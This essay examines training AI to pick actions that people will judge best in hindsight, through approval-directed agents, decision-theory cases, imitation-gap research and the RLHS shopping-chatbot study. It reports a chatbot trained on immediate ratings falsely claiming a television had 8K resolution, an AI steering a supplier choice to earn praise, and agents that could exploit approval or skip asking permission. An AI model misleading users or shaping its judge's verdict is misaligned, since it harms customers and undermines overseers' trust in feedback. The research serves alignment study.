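# Training AI to choose what people will judge best in hindsight: how close this comes to what is best, and whether it is safe

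## The proposal and the two claims made for it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. Nobody has yet written down what people want in a form that a very capable system could safely pursue to the letter, so one family of proposals makes human judgement the target. The AI predicts how people will judge the actions open to it and takes the one they will judge best. In the hindsight version, it takes the action that people will say was best once they know how things went.

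Suppose a pump manufacturer lets an AI choose its valve supplier for the coming year. Three companies bid. The cheapest will very probably deliver on time, but if it fails, the factory will stand idle for weeks. The second charges more and holds enough stock to make a failure very unlikely. The third charges even more for the same valves and reliability as the second, and sends its customers an attractive monthly report. A year later, the purchasing manager reviews the invoices and delivery records and says which supplier the firm should have picked.

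Her answer is a *hindsight verdict*, which is what people who know the outcome say was the best action in a given situation. She is the *judge*, the person or group whose verdicts or ratings the AI predicts or learns from. The choice also has an *objective value*, which is how good it is by a standard that does not depend on what anyone later says about it. For a year's supply of valves, the effect on the firm's profit is close enough to this value.

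"Best" by that standard still has two meanings. An action is *best on the evidence* if it has the highest expected objective value given what the chooser could know at the time. It is *best on the facts* if it has the highest objective value once everything relevant is known. If the cheapest supplier would have delivered all year, picking it was best on the facts but may still have been a poor decision. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same distinction for "wrong", as *Not knowing everything that matters* explains in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act is wrong in his fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in his evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, supposing those beliefs were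 true. Parfit thought that people who don't separate such senses end up disagreeing for no reason, and the same can easily happen with "best".

### Four targets

One way to train the AI that chooses the supplier is *imitation learning*, which trains a system to act as a human demonstrator would in the same situation. The AI would pick whichever supplier the purchasing manager would have picked. If she always renews the old contract, so does the AI. Even if it imitated her perfectly, it would repeat her mistakes as well as her good decisions.

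It could instead predict how she would rate each bid before anything has happened. People can often recognise a good plan they would not have thought of, so this allows better choices than her own, provided she can see their merit in advance. Much current training works roughly this way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, fit a second model to those ratings, and train the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people mostly give the ratings straight after the interaction. A rating of shopping advice then reflects how well the shopper expects the purchase to go, and the adviser has just influenced that expectation.

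Predicting her verdict a year later is a different task, and the difference is largest when a choice looks bad at first but turns out well. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder at the time and brilliant once the game was over. An AI that aimed for high ratings given beforehand would probably not have played it. *MONA* still favors such ratings, because a reward that depends on outcomes gives the agent a reason to arrange those outcomes. In its training method, an overseer scores how useful each step looks for what comes later, without using what the step actually led to. *MONA* accepts that this may rule out some excellent moves, but argues that the hindsight feedback of Liang's group is riskier for future systems more capable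 than people.

The AI could also maximise objective value and ignore what anyone says. This is feasible for valves, but for most decisions that matter, someone would first have to define objective value in a form a machine can compute. The other three targets exist because nobody knows how to do that.

Liang and colleagues define foresight and hindsight value mathematically. In their definitions, s is the state of the world after a conversation with a chatbot, z is the user's state of mind, and EU(s, z) is the utility the user can expect from there, given how someone in that state of mind will act. The *foresight value* is the average of EU(s, z) over the user's own beliefs about s. The *hindsight value* is the average of the same quantity over the beliefs of a world model that has not seen the conversation. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the user hopeful. Misplaced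 hope does not raise the hindsight value, and lowers it if the user goes on to buy the wrong thing. However, this definition makes hindsight more reliable than it is in real life, because it averages the user's true utility and so excludes the possibility that a person sees the outcome and misjudges it. The hindsight value is therefore closer to objective value than to a real person's judgment in hindsight.

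The same researchers also ran a study with 200 online participants in which the immediate rating, the later rating and the true utility diverged. Each participant had to find a product with a required feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, by questioning a chatbot that could see the product details. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the service again. One of the two chatbots had been trained on immediate ratings from a language model instead of people. Its users gave it an average of 3.74 at first and 2.65 the second time. Their true utility averaged −0.16, on a scale where buying nothing scores 0, an unsuitable product scores −1, and a suitable one scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. Even the second rating does not measure this utility, because a buyer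 who paid double the necessary price scores only 0.5 but never learned whether a cheaper product would have been suitable.

### From approval-directed agents to the hindsight verdict

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put forward the general idea in December 2014, in an essay that survives on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. Most people who worried about advanced AI at the time pictured machines with goals and asked how to make those goals agreeable. Christiano instead described an *approval-directed agent*, which chooses the action it expects its judge to rate highest rather than pursuing a goal of its own. In his example, the agent, Arthur, estimates how a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after long consideration.

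Arthur predicts what Hugh would say in an imagined rating session, so Hugh does not have to rate anything. In that session, Hugh may have a very long time to think, powerful computers, many assistants and "the benefit of hindsight". Christiano lists hindsight there as one of these resources and says no more about it.

The idea comes back in Christiano's sketch of an agent, Arthur, that learns from examples what a person, Hugh, approves of. At each step Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Hugh can enter a score for any action at any moment, including moments already past. If Arthur is clever enough, it eventually learns that "approval" refers to "whatever Hugh will retroactively input", and from then on it chooses actions by predicting Hugh's later judgement. Christiano thought this promising but said he would not want to use it where the stakes are high. He also noticed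 that the prediction is circular, because what Hugh says later depends on what Arthur does now, so Arthur has to predict its own actions as well as Hugh's judgement.

The Arbital essay has a simpler recipe for a system that can answer questions in plain language. The recipe is to ask the system, for each available action, what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give that action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, and then to take the action with the highest expected score.

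Christiano's claims for approval-direction were modest. Arthur takes only actions that look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how good the decisions can be. Christiano expected approval-direction to capture the benefits of goal-directed behaviour in most situations, and to fail more gently when the designers make a mistake. He left open whether it could be as useful without an extremely powerful overseer, though he was "cautiously optimistic". He also did not want Hugh to score actions by results alone. One of his two remedies was for Hugh to give the highest score to the action that was best before the outcome was known. If Hugh instead gave it to whichever action turned out best, Arthur would cross a bridge that will probably hold, despite the risk of collapse.

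The idea is still used, mostly in the form that avoids hindsight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Christiano with approval feedback and recommends it as a way to recover some of the performance lost when developers train an agent only on near-term results. It reports that methods for limiting how hard a system optimises have generally not been tried on frontier systems, with the combination of near-term training and approval feedback as a notable exception. It also grants that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

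A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed choosing an AI's actions solely by what people would judge best in hindsight. Its author wants to avoid reinforcement learning, in which a system maximises a reward that is only a measure of what people want. If the reward is the reading on a brain scanner that detects happiness, the system may tamper with the scanner without making anyone happier. Instead, developers would train a model to predict human-written text, then train it further on a general collection of questions and answers. When a decision comes up, they would give the model the situation and a description of the relevant values and goals, and ask what the best action is. The agent would then do what the answer says. The proposal requires a model with no aims of its own regarding the world, and the author thinks ordinary supervised training is very likely to produce one.

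The claim that such a model would choose what people judge best in hindsight rests on an argument about its training data. The model returns the answer most likely to appear in that data. The answers come from people, who know only what they think was best, not what was objectively best. A superintelligent model would take this into account, so it would return the action that people are most likely to consider best after the fact. This last step is doubtful, because much of what people write about decisions is advice given beforehand, and a model trained on it might return the conventional advice. The proposal does include adding later verdicts on the agent's own actions to the training data, which would make answers based on hindsight more likely.

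The author then makes two claims, each in one sentence. The first is that the gap between what people will consider best in hindsight and what is actually best "is small". The second is that acting on the predicted verdict is "no less safe than making those decisions ourselves without AI". The author neither estimates the gap nor argues that it is small. The author does suggest asking the model for the action with the highest expected value given what it would know after using the time available to think, so "actually best" should mean best given the evidence. The author expects the model to return the action people will judge best in hindsight instead, but holds that the difference hardly matters. The author also admits that the method could fail, particularly where people's later verdict depends on the model's answer. The post seems to have drawn no replies, and the work relevant to its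 two claims comes from researchers who were mostly studying other questions.

### Adding up the gap

The first claim is about the gap between the best available choice and what a real system does. Several unrelated things can contribute to this gap, so the accounting below lists them separately. It is a bookkeeping device, not a published result, and uses only subtraction. Let V(a) be the expected objective value of action a, given what the chooser could know at the time. The figures for the valve contract are invented.

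| Action | What it is | In the valve case | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | best on the evidence | the second bidder | 100 |
| a1 | most likely to be best on the facts | the cheapest bidder | 70 |
| a2 | the one real judges are most likely to call best | the second bidder | 100 |
| a3 | the one chosen when the choice can alter the verdict | the third bidder | 85 |
| a4 | what a trained system does | the cheapest bidder | 70 |

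The shortfall is the sum of four differences:

V(a0) − V(a4) = [V(a0) − V(a1)] + [V(a1) − V(a2)] + [V(a2) − V(a3)] + [V(a3) − V(a4)]

With these figures it comes to 30 − 30 + 15 + 15 = 30.

The first difference is 30 because the cheapest bidder would turn out best in most years but would do a lot of damage in the others. This difference can never be negative, since a0 is by definition the action with the highest V. The second difference can be negative, and it is here because the purchasing manager is prejudiced by her memory of an earlier stoppage. She will call the second bidder best even after a year in which the cheapest would have done the job, and this happens to cancel the first error.

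The third difference arises because the AI's choice affects the verdict. The AI predicts that the manager will praise the third bidder, so it picks that company. She does praise it, because she has received twelve handsome reports from it, which she would never have seen if the AI had picked another company. This is a *self-confirming verdict*, one that comes true because the AI acted on its prediction of it. The last difference covers errors in training. For example, the ratings the system learned from may have favoured low prices, so it picks the cheapest bidder regardless of what the manager would say.

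The total cannot be negative either, so a gain at one step can only offset a loss at another. It is therefore risky to judge the total gap from any one step, or to assume that fixing a step will shrink it. If the manager dropped her prejudice and judged strictly by the facts, a2 would become the cheapest bidder, and an AI that predicted her perfectly but could not influence her would do worse than before.

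The second claim instead compares a4 with the *unaided baseline*, which is the decisions people would have made without AI and the results of those decisions. A firm whose manager always renews a bad contract could gain from an AI that falls well short of a0. But a system that comes very close to a0 on average might still be less safe than the people it replaced, if its rare errors are the kind they would never have made.

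## The action most likely to look best afterwards can be a bad bet

Suppose that a judge looking back learns how every option would have turned out, including those nobody took, and always names the action that was best on the facts. Suppose also that the AI cannot influence her answer and has accurate probabilities for what she will say. The AI can still choose badly if it takes the action she is most likely to name. The loss is V(a0) − V(a1), the first of the four differences that make up the total gap.

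### Verdicts without stakes

In Christiano's bridge example on Arbital, Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing therefore has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses.

Christiano assigned no values to the outcomes, so suppose that a collapse is a loss of 1,000, a detour is a loss of 1 and a safe crossing is no loss. Crossing turns out best 99% of the time, but its expected loss is 10, ten times that of the detour. If a collapse were a loss of a million, the expected loss from crossing would be about 10,000, but its expected rating would still be 0.99. Hugh's ratings record which option was best in each case but not by how much. An AI that relies on them crosses whenever a collapse is less likely than not, while a driver who wants the lowest expected loss crosses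 only if the chance of collapse is below one in a thousand, assuming a collapse is a loss of 1,000.

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) makes the same point with a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best action given the actual facts, but a driver still shouldn't do it. If the risk were hitting a mud puddle instead of a car, speeding through could be the right choice, even with the same odds and the same ranking of outcomes.

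There is a simple limit on the loss. Let q be the probability that a1 turns out to be best, and let D be the most by which any other action could beat it. Whenever a1 is best, a0 does no better. The rest of the time, a0 does better by at most D. So:

V(a0) − V(a1) ≤ (1 − q) × D

For the bridge, q is 0.99 and D is 999, so the limit is 9.99, and the actual loss is 9. The gap is therefore small when mistakes do little harm or when the AI is nearly certain what will turn out best, but the higher the stakes, the more certain it has to be. Arthur usually won't know exactly what Hugh will say, but Christiano notes that if Arthur does, Hugh can simply rate the best action 1 and the rest 0.

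If an AI sends trucks over a hundred such bridges, each time taking the action that the judge is 99% likely to name as best, there is a 63% chance that at least one bridge will collapse, assuming the risks are independent.

### Good choices that are never best on the facts

The detour is best on the rare occasions when the bridge would have collapsed, but some good choices are never best once all the facts are known. Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss a case from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Water is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

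| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should clearly block neither shaft. But a judge who knows where the miners were will never choose blocking neither, because blocking the right shaft would have saved one more miner. The AI will therefore give that answer a probability of zero and block one of the shafts. If the evidence starts to favour shaft A, the AI will block A once the probability that the miners are there passes 50%, although blocking A saves more lives on average than blocking neither only when that probability is above 90%.

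Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, gave a medical version. Jill is treating John for a minor skin complaint and has three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though a judge who knows what each drug does will always say that another drug would have been better.

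These cases belong to a dispute about whether people ought to do what is best given the facts or what is best given their evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane call these views objectivism and subjectivism. The best argument for subjectivism is that people have to decide with the information they have. Telling Jill to prescribe whichever drug is the cure doesn't help her, because she doesn't know which drug that is.

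Objectivists reply, in an argument Kolodny and MacFarlane trace to G. E. Moore, that people can be justified in claiming they ought to do something if it is probably the best thing to do on the facts. This is very close to the AI's rule, and the same examples count against it. The rescuers know for certain that blocking neither shaft is not best on the facts, so Moore's reply cannot explain why they should do it. The intersection example shows that a high probability of being best isn't enough either.

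The best argument for objectivism comes from advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." She is disagreeing with them, but she can't be disagreeing about what their own evidence supports, because they have already worked that out correctly. The philosopher Judith Thomson said that when people ask her for moral advice, she sees it as her job to find out the facts, as well as what they believe.

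Kolodny and MacFarlane reject both views. They also reject the usual compromise, that "ought" has one sense relative to the facts and another relative to the evidence, because then the adviser and the rescuers wouldn't actually be disagreeing. They focus on an argument that looks valid. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in A or B, so the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept the premises but deny that the conclusion follows, which requires them to give up the general rule that "if P, then Q" and "P" together imply "Q". An AI that predicts hindsight verdicts acts on the conclusion they reject, because the judge would favor blocking whichever shaft the miners turned out to be in.

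The argument from advice doesn't justify the AI's choice. The adviser tells the rescuers what she knows while they can still use it, and on either view they should then block shaft A. But the judge gives her verdict after the flood, so when the AI acts, it has only a probability for each verdict she might give.

Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the standard of being best on the facts also rests on a dubious assumption about what would have happened if people had acted differently. If John takes drug A, nobody sees what drug B would have done to him, so assuming that the perfect judge knows this is generous to the proposal. The evidence-based standard can be hard to apply too. The philosopher Fred Feldman, who retells Jackson's case, argues that switching to expected utility does not let utilitarians answer the charge that their theory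 is impractical. Expected utility may be the right thing for Jill to maximise and still be hard for her to work out.

### Why the judge never orders the test

Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases. The right treatment is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. A test identifies the disease with certainty but reduces the value of the outcome by 1.

| Action | Value if disease X | Value if disease Y | Average |
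|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for X | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Treat for Y | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Test, then treat | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Testing first is worth 9 and treating at once is worth 0. But whichever disease it was, a judge who knows it will say that the doctor should have treated it straight away and saved the cost of the test. To her the test would be a waste, because she already has the information it would provide.

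In general, let U(a, s) be the value of action a if the true situation is s. The average value of the judge's choices is E[max U], because she finds out s and then picks the best action for it. Someone who has to choose first can get at most max E[U], the highest average that any one action achieves. The judge's average is never lower:

E[max U] ≥ max E[U]

In each situation, the best action for that situation does at least as well as any fixed action. Choosing the best action each time therefore does at least as well on average as the best fixed action. The difference between these two averages is the *value of perfect information*, which is the most that the chooser should give up to learn the true situation before acting. If the doctor has only the two treatments to choose from, it is 10 − 0 = 10, so a test that lowers the payoff by 1 is well worth running. For the miners it is one life.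 For the bridge it is 0.99, because a driver who knew the truth would lose 1 to the detour only one time in a hundred, instead of every time. An inspection that lowered the payoff by 0.5 would be well worth making, but the judge would never recommend it.

Asking a person for permission is also a way of gathering information. If a judge knows that permission would have been granted, she may well say that the AI should have gone ahead without asking. An AI that acts on such verdicts will ask too rarely, which matters most when it is wrong about what people want. Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, a person should sometimes make the AI consult them even if it correctly knows the answer, so that it will also ask when it only thinks it knows.

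### The same mistake in planning and machine learning

Researchers have built systems that use hindsight to plan or learn, and the inequality helps explain when they work. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) studied one such method, *hindsight optimisation*, in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*. To evaluate a next step, the planner samples many futures in which the result of every later chance event is already fixed. It finds the best plan for each future and averages the values of those plans. This accounts for the stakes, which counting how often the step turns out best would not. But the method assumes that the planner will already know how future chance events turn out when it makes its later choices.

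Suppose the planner can join a game where the player calls a coin toss, winning 1 for a correct call and losing 2 for a wrong one. A real player loses 0.5 per game on average. But the planner picks its call separately in each sampled future, where the result of the toss is already fixed, so it values the game at 1 and joins. Yoon and colleagues found that their planner beat several others on many problems, but they also gave examples where the approach goes wrong.

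In *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017) trained robots to copy a "clairvoyant oracle", a planner with a full map of the world. The robot has only its own observations, so it learns to take the action with the highest oracle value averaged over the worlds that those observations allow. Choudhury and colleagues proved that this policy matches an older method, QMDP, which in effect assumes that all uncertainty will be gone after the next action. QMDP often works very well, but it does not take actions to gain information.

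Adding an option to wait a day, with a penalty of 0.1, shows why. QMDP values the test at 9 but waiting at 9.9, because it assumes the disease will be known tomorrow even without the test. So it waits, and the next day the same calculation makes it wait again.

Even so, the robots in this work collected up to 39% more reward than the best existing rules for gathering information. The tasks rewarded the information itself, such as how much of an object's surface the robot had seen, so even an oracle with a full map had to go and look. The problem arises when information is only a means to something else.

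*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which the action most likely to look best afterwards is a bad bet. There are N doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the player can find only by trial and error. The others open freely, and one of them, different each time, gives 2, while the rest give −2. An expert who knows which door gives 2 opens it at once and never tries the code. A student who copies the expert without this knowledge learns to open one of the free doors at random, for an average reward of −2(N − 3)/(N − 1). With ten doors this is about −1.56, when learning the code would have given 1. Choosing the single door that the expert is most likely to open doesn't help, since the free doors are all equally likely.

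Weihs and colleagues call the difference between what the expert does and what the student learns the *imitation gap*. They proved that a student who imitates perfectly ends up with the average of the expert's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student. More data cannot fix this. Two recent robotics experiments fit the result:

- In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), robots had to choose the correct arm for a task. When the human operators already knew the relevant visual cue and did not search for it in their demonstrations, the robots chose correctly about half the time. When the demonstrations included the search, they always did.
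- *RAIL* (2026) repeated a set of failed imitation experiments after giving teacher and student the same information. All four imitation methods then matched or came close to the teacher, which suggests that the missing information had been a main cause of the failures.

A related mistake is to learn from whatever turned out well. Some systems learn to predict which action people or programs took in cases that ended with a given score, and then take the action they predict for a high score. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this goes wrong in a small gambling game. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. If the training data contain each action equally often, a third of the cases that ended with a score of 1 come from the gamble. A system that learns from those cases gambles a third of the time and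 averages −0.17, however much data it has, because those cases leave out the gambles that lost. The perfect judge would know about the losses, but a collection of success stories leaves them out too.

In their experiments, a system of this kind averaged −0.02 on the gambling game, where the best possible average was 1. Their own method, ESPER, scored 1.0 on the same game. ESPER groups cases by what the agent did and labels each case with the average result of its group. On versions of Connect Four and 2048 that involve chance, ESPER scored 0.99 and 0.81, while the system that learned from raw scores got 0.80 and 0.57.

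The imitation gap has since appeared in work on language models too. In *self-distillation*, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, often the correct answer to a problem, and the student learns to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities without seeing that information. This is close to training an AI on the judgement of someone who already knows how things turned out. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a small model could still reach a correct answer after starting a solution badly. It did so in 77% of cases with the reference solution and 37% without it. The student cannot in general copy this advantage. At best, it can match the teacher's average over the reference solutions that might apply.

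*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones in which every digit is the same. The student picks each digit at random, so it almost always fails when the string is long. The teacher knows what the last digit of the student's string will be and writes that digit in every position, so it always succeeds. But the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the student has written before it. The teacher's advice therefore averages out to a coin toss at every step, which is what the student was already doing.

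Teacher models that know the answer may also teach overconfidence. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, describes experiments in which the extra information helped ordinary instruction-following models but lowered the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms. The review attributes the drop to the teacher, which stops hesitating when it knows the answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also found that this training can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty, and warns that it may make wrong answers more confident.

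*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests this more directly. Two models each trained on 800 of their own solutions, written after being told not to express doubt. Every solution had the correct answer, but accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. No teacher saw the answers, so the experiment shows only that removing doubt can be harmful. But doubt can prompt a model to check its work, which is much like ordering a test, and a teacher who has the answer doesn't need to check.

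Some hindsight is useful to the student. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a finding that self-distillation works when the extra information is a rule that applies to many problems and fails when it is the answer to a single one. The same is probably true of verdicts reached in hindsight. If looking back shows that bridges of a certain design are weak, an AI can use this next time, but it learns nothing comparable from being told that one particular gamble succeeded.

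### Rating by the stakes

Christiano suggested two fixes and thought Hugh should probably use both. One is to make Hugh's ratings reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are, as far as he knows. Crossing a bridge that collapses then gets a terrible rating, while an unnecessary detour lowers the rating only a little. If the ratings match objective value, the action with the highest expected rating is the best one given the evidence. This works for the miners and the drugs, and for the test as long as Hugh rates testing and the treatment that follows as one plan.

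However, the rating scale has to be fine enough. Suppose Hugh rates from 1 to 5 and gives a collapse 1, a safe crossing 5, and a detour 4 if the bridge would have held or 5 if it would have collapsed. Crossing then averages 4.96 and the detour 4.01, so Arthur crosses. He would take the detour only if Hugh deducted less than about 0.04 points for unnecessary caution. Few people rate that precisely, and for rarer disasters the deduction would have to be even smaller.

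The AI must also average over the ratings it might receive. If it predicts only the most likely rating for each action, it will expect a 5 for crossing and go ahead. This is a problem for the 2026 forum post, whose model returns the most likely answer. Even if the agent asked that model for scores, it would also need the probability of each score, and either the agent or the model would have to do the averaging.

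Some evidence from robotics suggests that scores work better than demonstrations. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) argues that imitation is a poor way to teach robots to gather information, partly because people find this awkward to demonstrate. Its method uses hidden information during training to estimate how valuable the robot's actions are, without making the robot copy what an informed expert would do. Robots trained this way learned to search for things in eight settings. But they also learned from the results of their own attempts, so this was reinforcement learning and not just the prediction of a judge's scores.

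### Rating what was best beforehand

Christiano's other fix is to have Hugh rate which action was best given what was known beforehand. Hugh would then approve of the detour even if the bridge turned out to be safe. Luck would no longer affect his rating, so the action most likely to win his approval would be the one that is best on the evidence.

For this to work, Hugh has to know what evidence Arthur had. Christiano says it helps if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities Arthur is considering. Kolodny and MacFarlane's variant of the miners case shows what can happen when the judge lacks that evidence. An adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow. She can see that blocking shaft A will save nine miners for certain, while blocking neither shaft will save all ten or none. If the AI knows this too, it should block A. A judge who knows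 only what the rescuers knew would think that blocking neither was best beforehand, and would mark the AI down for a good decision. The judge would also have to ignore the outcome, and people often fault good decisions that turn out badly through bad luck.

Several machine learning methods do something similar by making the expert more like the student. *Racing the Clock* (2026) trains a robot's navigation on a planner that has to search rooms without knowing where the object is, and compares this with training on a planner that does know. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) lets the expert use hidden information, but keeps its behaviour close to that of an expert without it. The paper describes a trade-off in which extra information makes the expert better but harder to copy.

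Other methods don't rely on the expert where it acts on knowledge the student lacks. Weihs and colleagues propose that the student copy the expert only where it could in principle reproduce the expert's actions, and learn from rewards elsewhere. This would bring back the reinforcement learning that the forum post's proposal is meant to avoid. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a method that needs no rewards during training, but requires designers to specify in advance how large the penalty for exploring is likely to be. The agent can then decide to explore even though no expert demonstrated it.

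### Changing the question

The forum post tries to solve the problem by defining "best" in its question as having the highest expected utility given what the model itself knows. Taken literally, this definition gives the right answer in every example here. The model should take the detour, block neither shaft, prescribe drug A and order the test.

But the post's definition no longer describes what people would judge best. Suppose the model detects a pattern in a bridge's vibrations and correctly estimates a 5% chance of collapse. The inspectors missed the pattern and think the chance is one in a million. By the definition, taking the detour is best. The inspectors would call crossing the best choice beforehand, and they would say the same afterwards if the bridge held.

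If the model recommends the detour, it is using its own evidence to work out which action is best, rather than predicting what people will say. People contribute only the description of values and goals in the prompt. This may well be a better target, but the post's argument for safety was that people would endorse the action in hindsight, and here they might not. The case for safety would have to depend on the model's estimates being accurate and the description of values being good enough to act on.

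If the model recommends crossing, it is still predicting what people will judge best, and the new wording has not narrowed the gap. The later verdicts that the post would add to the training data could push the model toward recommending crossing. If people base those verdicts on what happened, the model may learn that "best" means best on the facts, even though the prompt defines it differently.

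The judge could apply the post's definition herself if the model showed her the vibration data and its 5% estimate. She could then agree that the detour was the right choice even though the bridge held. Her verdict would be a human judgment based on the model's evidence, but it would only be as good as her ability to check the 5%, since the bridge would probably hold under either estimate.

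## What seeing the outcome corrects in human judgement, and what it does not

The perfect judge in the bridge and mine examples always knew which action had turned out best, yet predicting her answer still led to bad choices. Real judges also make mistakes, both before and after they see the outcome. The case for hindsight is that the mistakes they make before seeing the outcome are worse, partly because the AI can cause them.

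### Why ratings given on the spot reward false hope

A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice immediately is rating the results the chatbot led her to expect. If its training rewards high ratings, the chatbot can get them by giving better advice or by making bad advice sound good.

In a simulation by Liang and colleagues, a customer choosing among three televisions wanted the cheapest one with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see that one set had 8K resolution and cost $1,438, and that another cost $1,010 and had no resolution listed. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and she chose it. In one set of training runs, chatbots trained this way earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true utility averaged −0.71, compared with 0 if they had bought nothing.

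The remedy that Liang's group proposes, *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS), delays the rating until after a simulated outcome:

1. A language model plays a customer and asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of their features, which the customer can't see.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A *world model*, which is a model that predicts what happens next, works out the result, such as whether the new television has the resolution she needs.
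4. A language model acting as the judge sees the result as well as the conversation. It compares this with a visit to a second store and picks the better service.
5. The developers use about 10,000 of these comparisons to train the chatbot to give the kind of service the judge prefers.

The third step removes the reward for exaggeration. The world model predicts the result without reading the conversation, so praising a television does not improve its predicted resolution. Exaggeration can therefore raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value. The chatbot can still raise the hindsight value by leading the customer to a better choice, which is what the developers want.

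The world model can be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about them. A fairly poor world model was good enough in the experiments. True utility averaged 0.18 when a large model predicted the results and 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model predicted them. Both are far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

### How long the judge has to wait

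Some results take a long time to appear, so a judge who looks too early may miss most of them. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Suppose every step after the conversation brings a reward between r_min and r_max, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ slightly below 1. Let R(o) be the total reward from one course of events, o, and R(o′) the total from another. The judge sees the first N steps of each and says which she prefers.

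The theorem assumes that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she usually prefers the course with the higher reward, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. The probability that she prefers o then lies between

σ(β[R(o) − R(o′) − e]) and σ(β[R(o) − R(o′) + e]), where e = γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and 0 into one half. β measures how consistent the judge is. The error term e is the most that the steps she hasn't seen could add to or subtract from the difference.

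With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is about 100. The error term then shrinks as follows:

| Steps the judge sees after the conversation (N) | Error term (e) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 100 | about 36 |
| 500 | about 0.65 |

After 100 steps, the judge could still prefer the worse course, even when the other is better by 30. After 500, she will more often than not prefer the better one whenever the difference is above 0.65. How long she must watch depends heavily on γ. If γ is 0.999, the highest possible total is about 1,000 and the error after 500 steps is still about 606, so she would have to watch roughly ten times as long for the same relative accuracy.

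Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0. The theorem then guarantees almost nothing, since the error could be nearly as large as the highest possible total. But people who rate on the spot guess at the future, whereas this version of the theorem implies that they ignore it. The theorem does not cover those guesses or the chatbot's influence on them. It shows only that a judge who sees more of the results misses less of the reward.

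It also assumes that the judge correctly values whatever she has seen. R is the true reward, and her choices follow it apart from random errors. If she blames the AI for bad luck or forgets how uncertain things looked at the time, waiting longer before she judges won't necessarily help.

### What happened with real customers

The study with 200 online participants compared a chatbot trained on immediate ratings with one trained through RLHS. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used each chatbot. After learning whether the product met their needs, buyers could keep or return it, and the researchers used the returns to measure regret.

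| Measure | Immediate ratings | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the spot, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why on-the-spot ratings were a poor guide. The two chatbots' ratings differed by only 0.05, although one chatbot left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. After people had seen the outcome, the ratings differed by more than one point, in the right direction.

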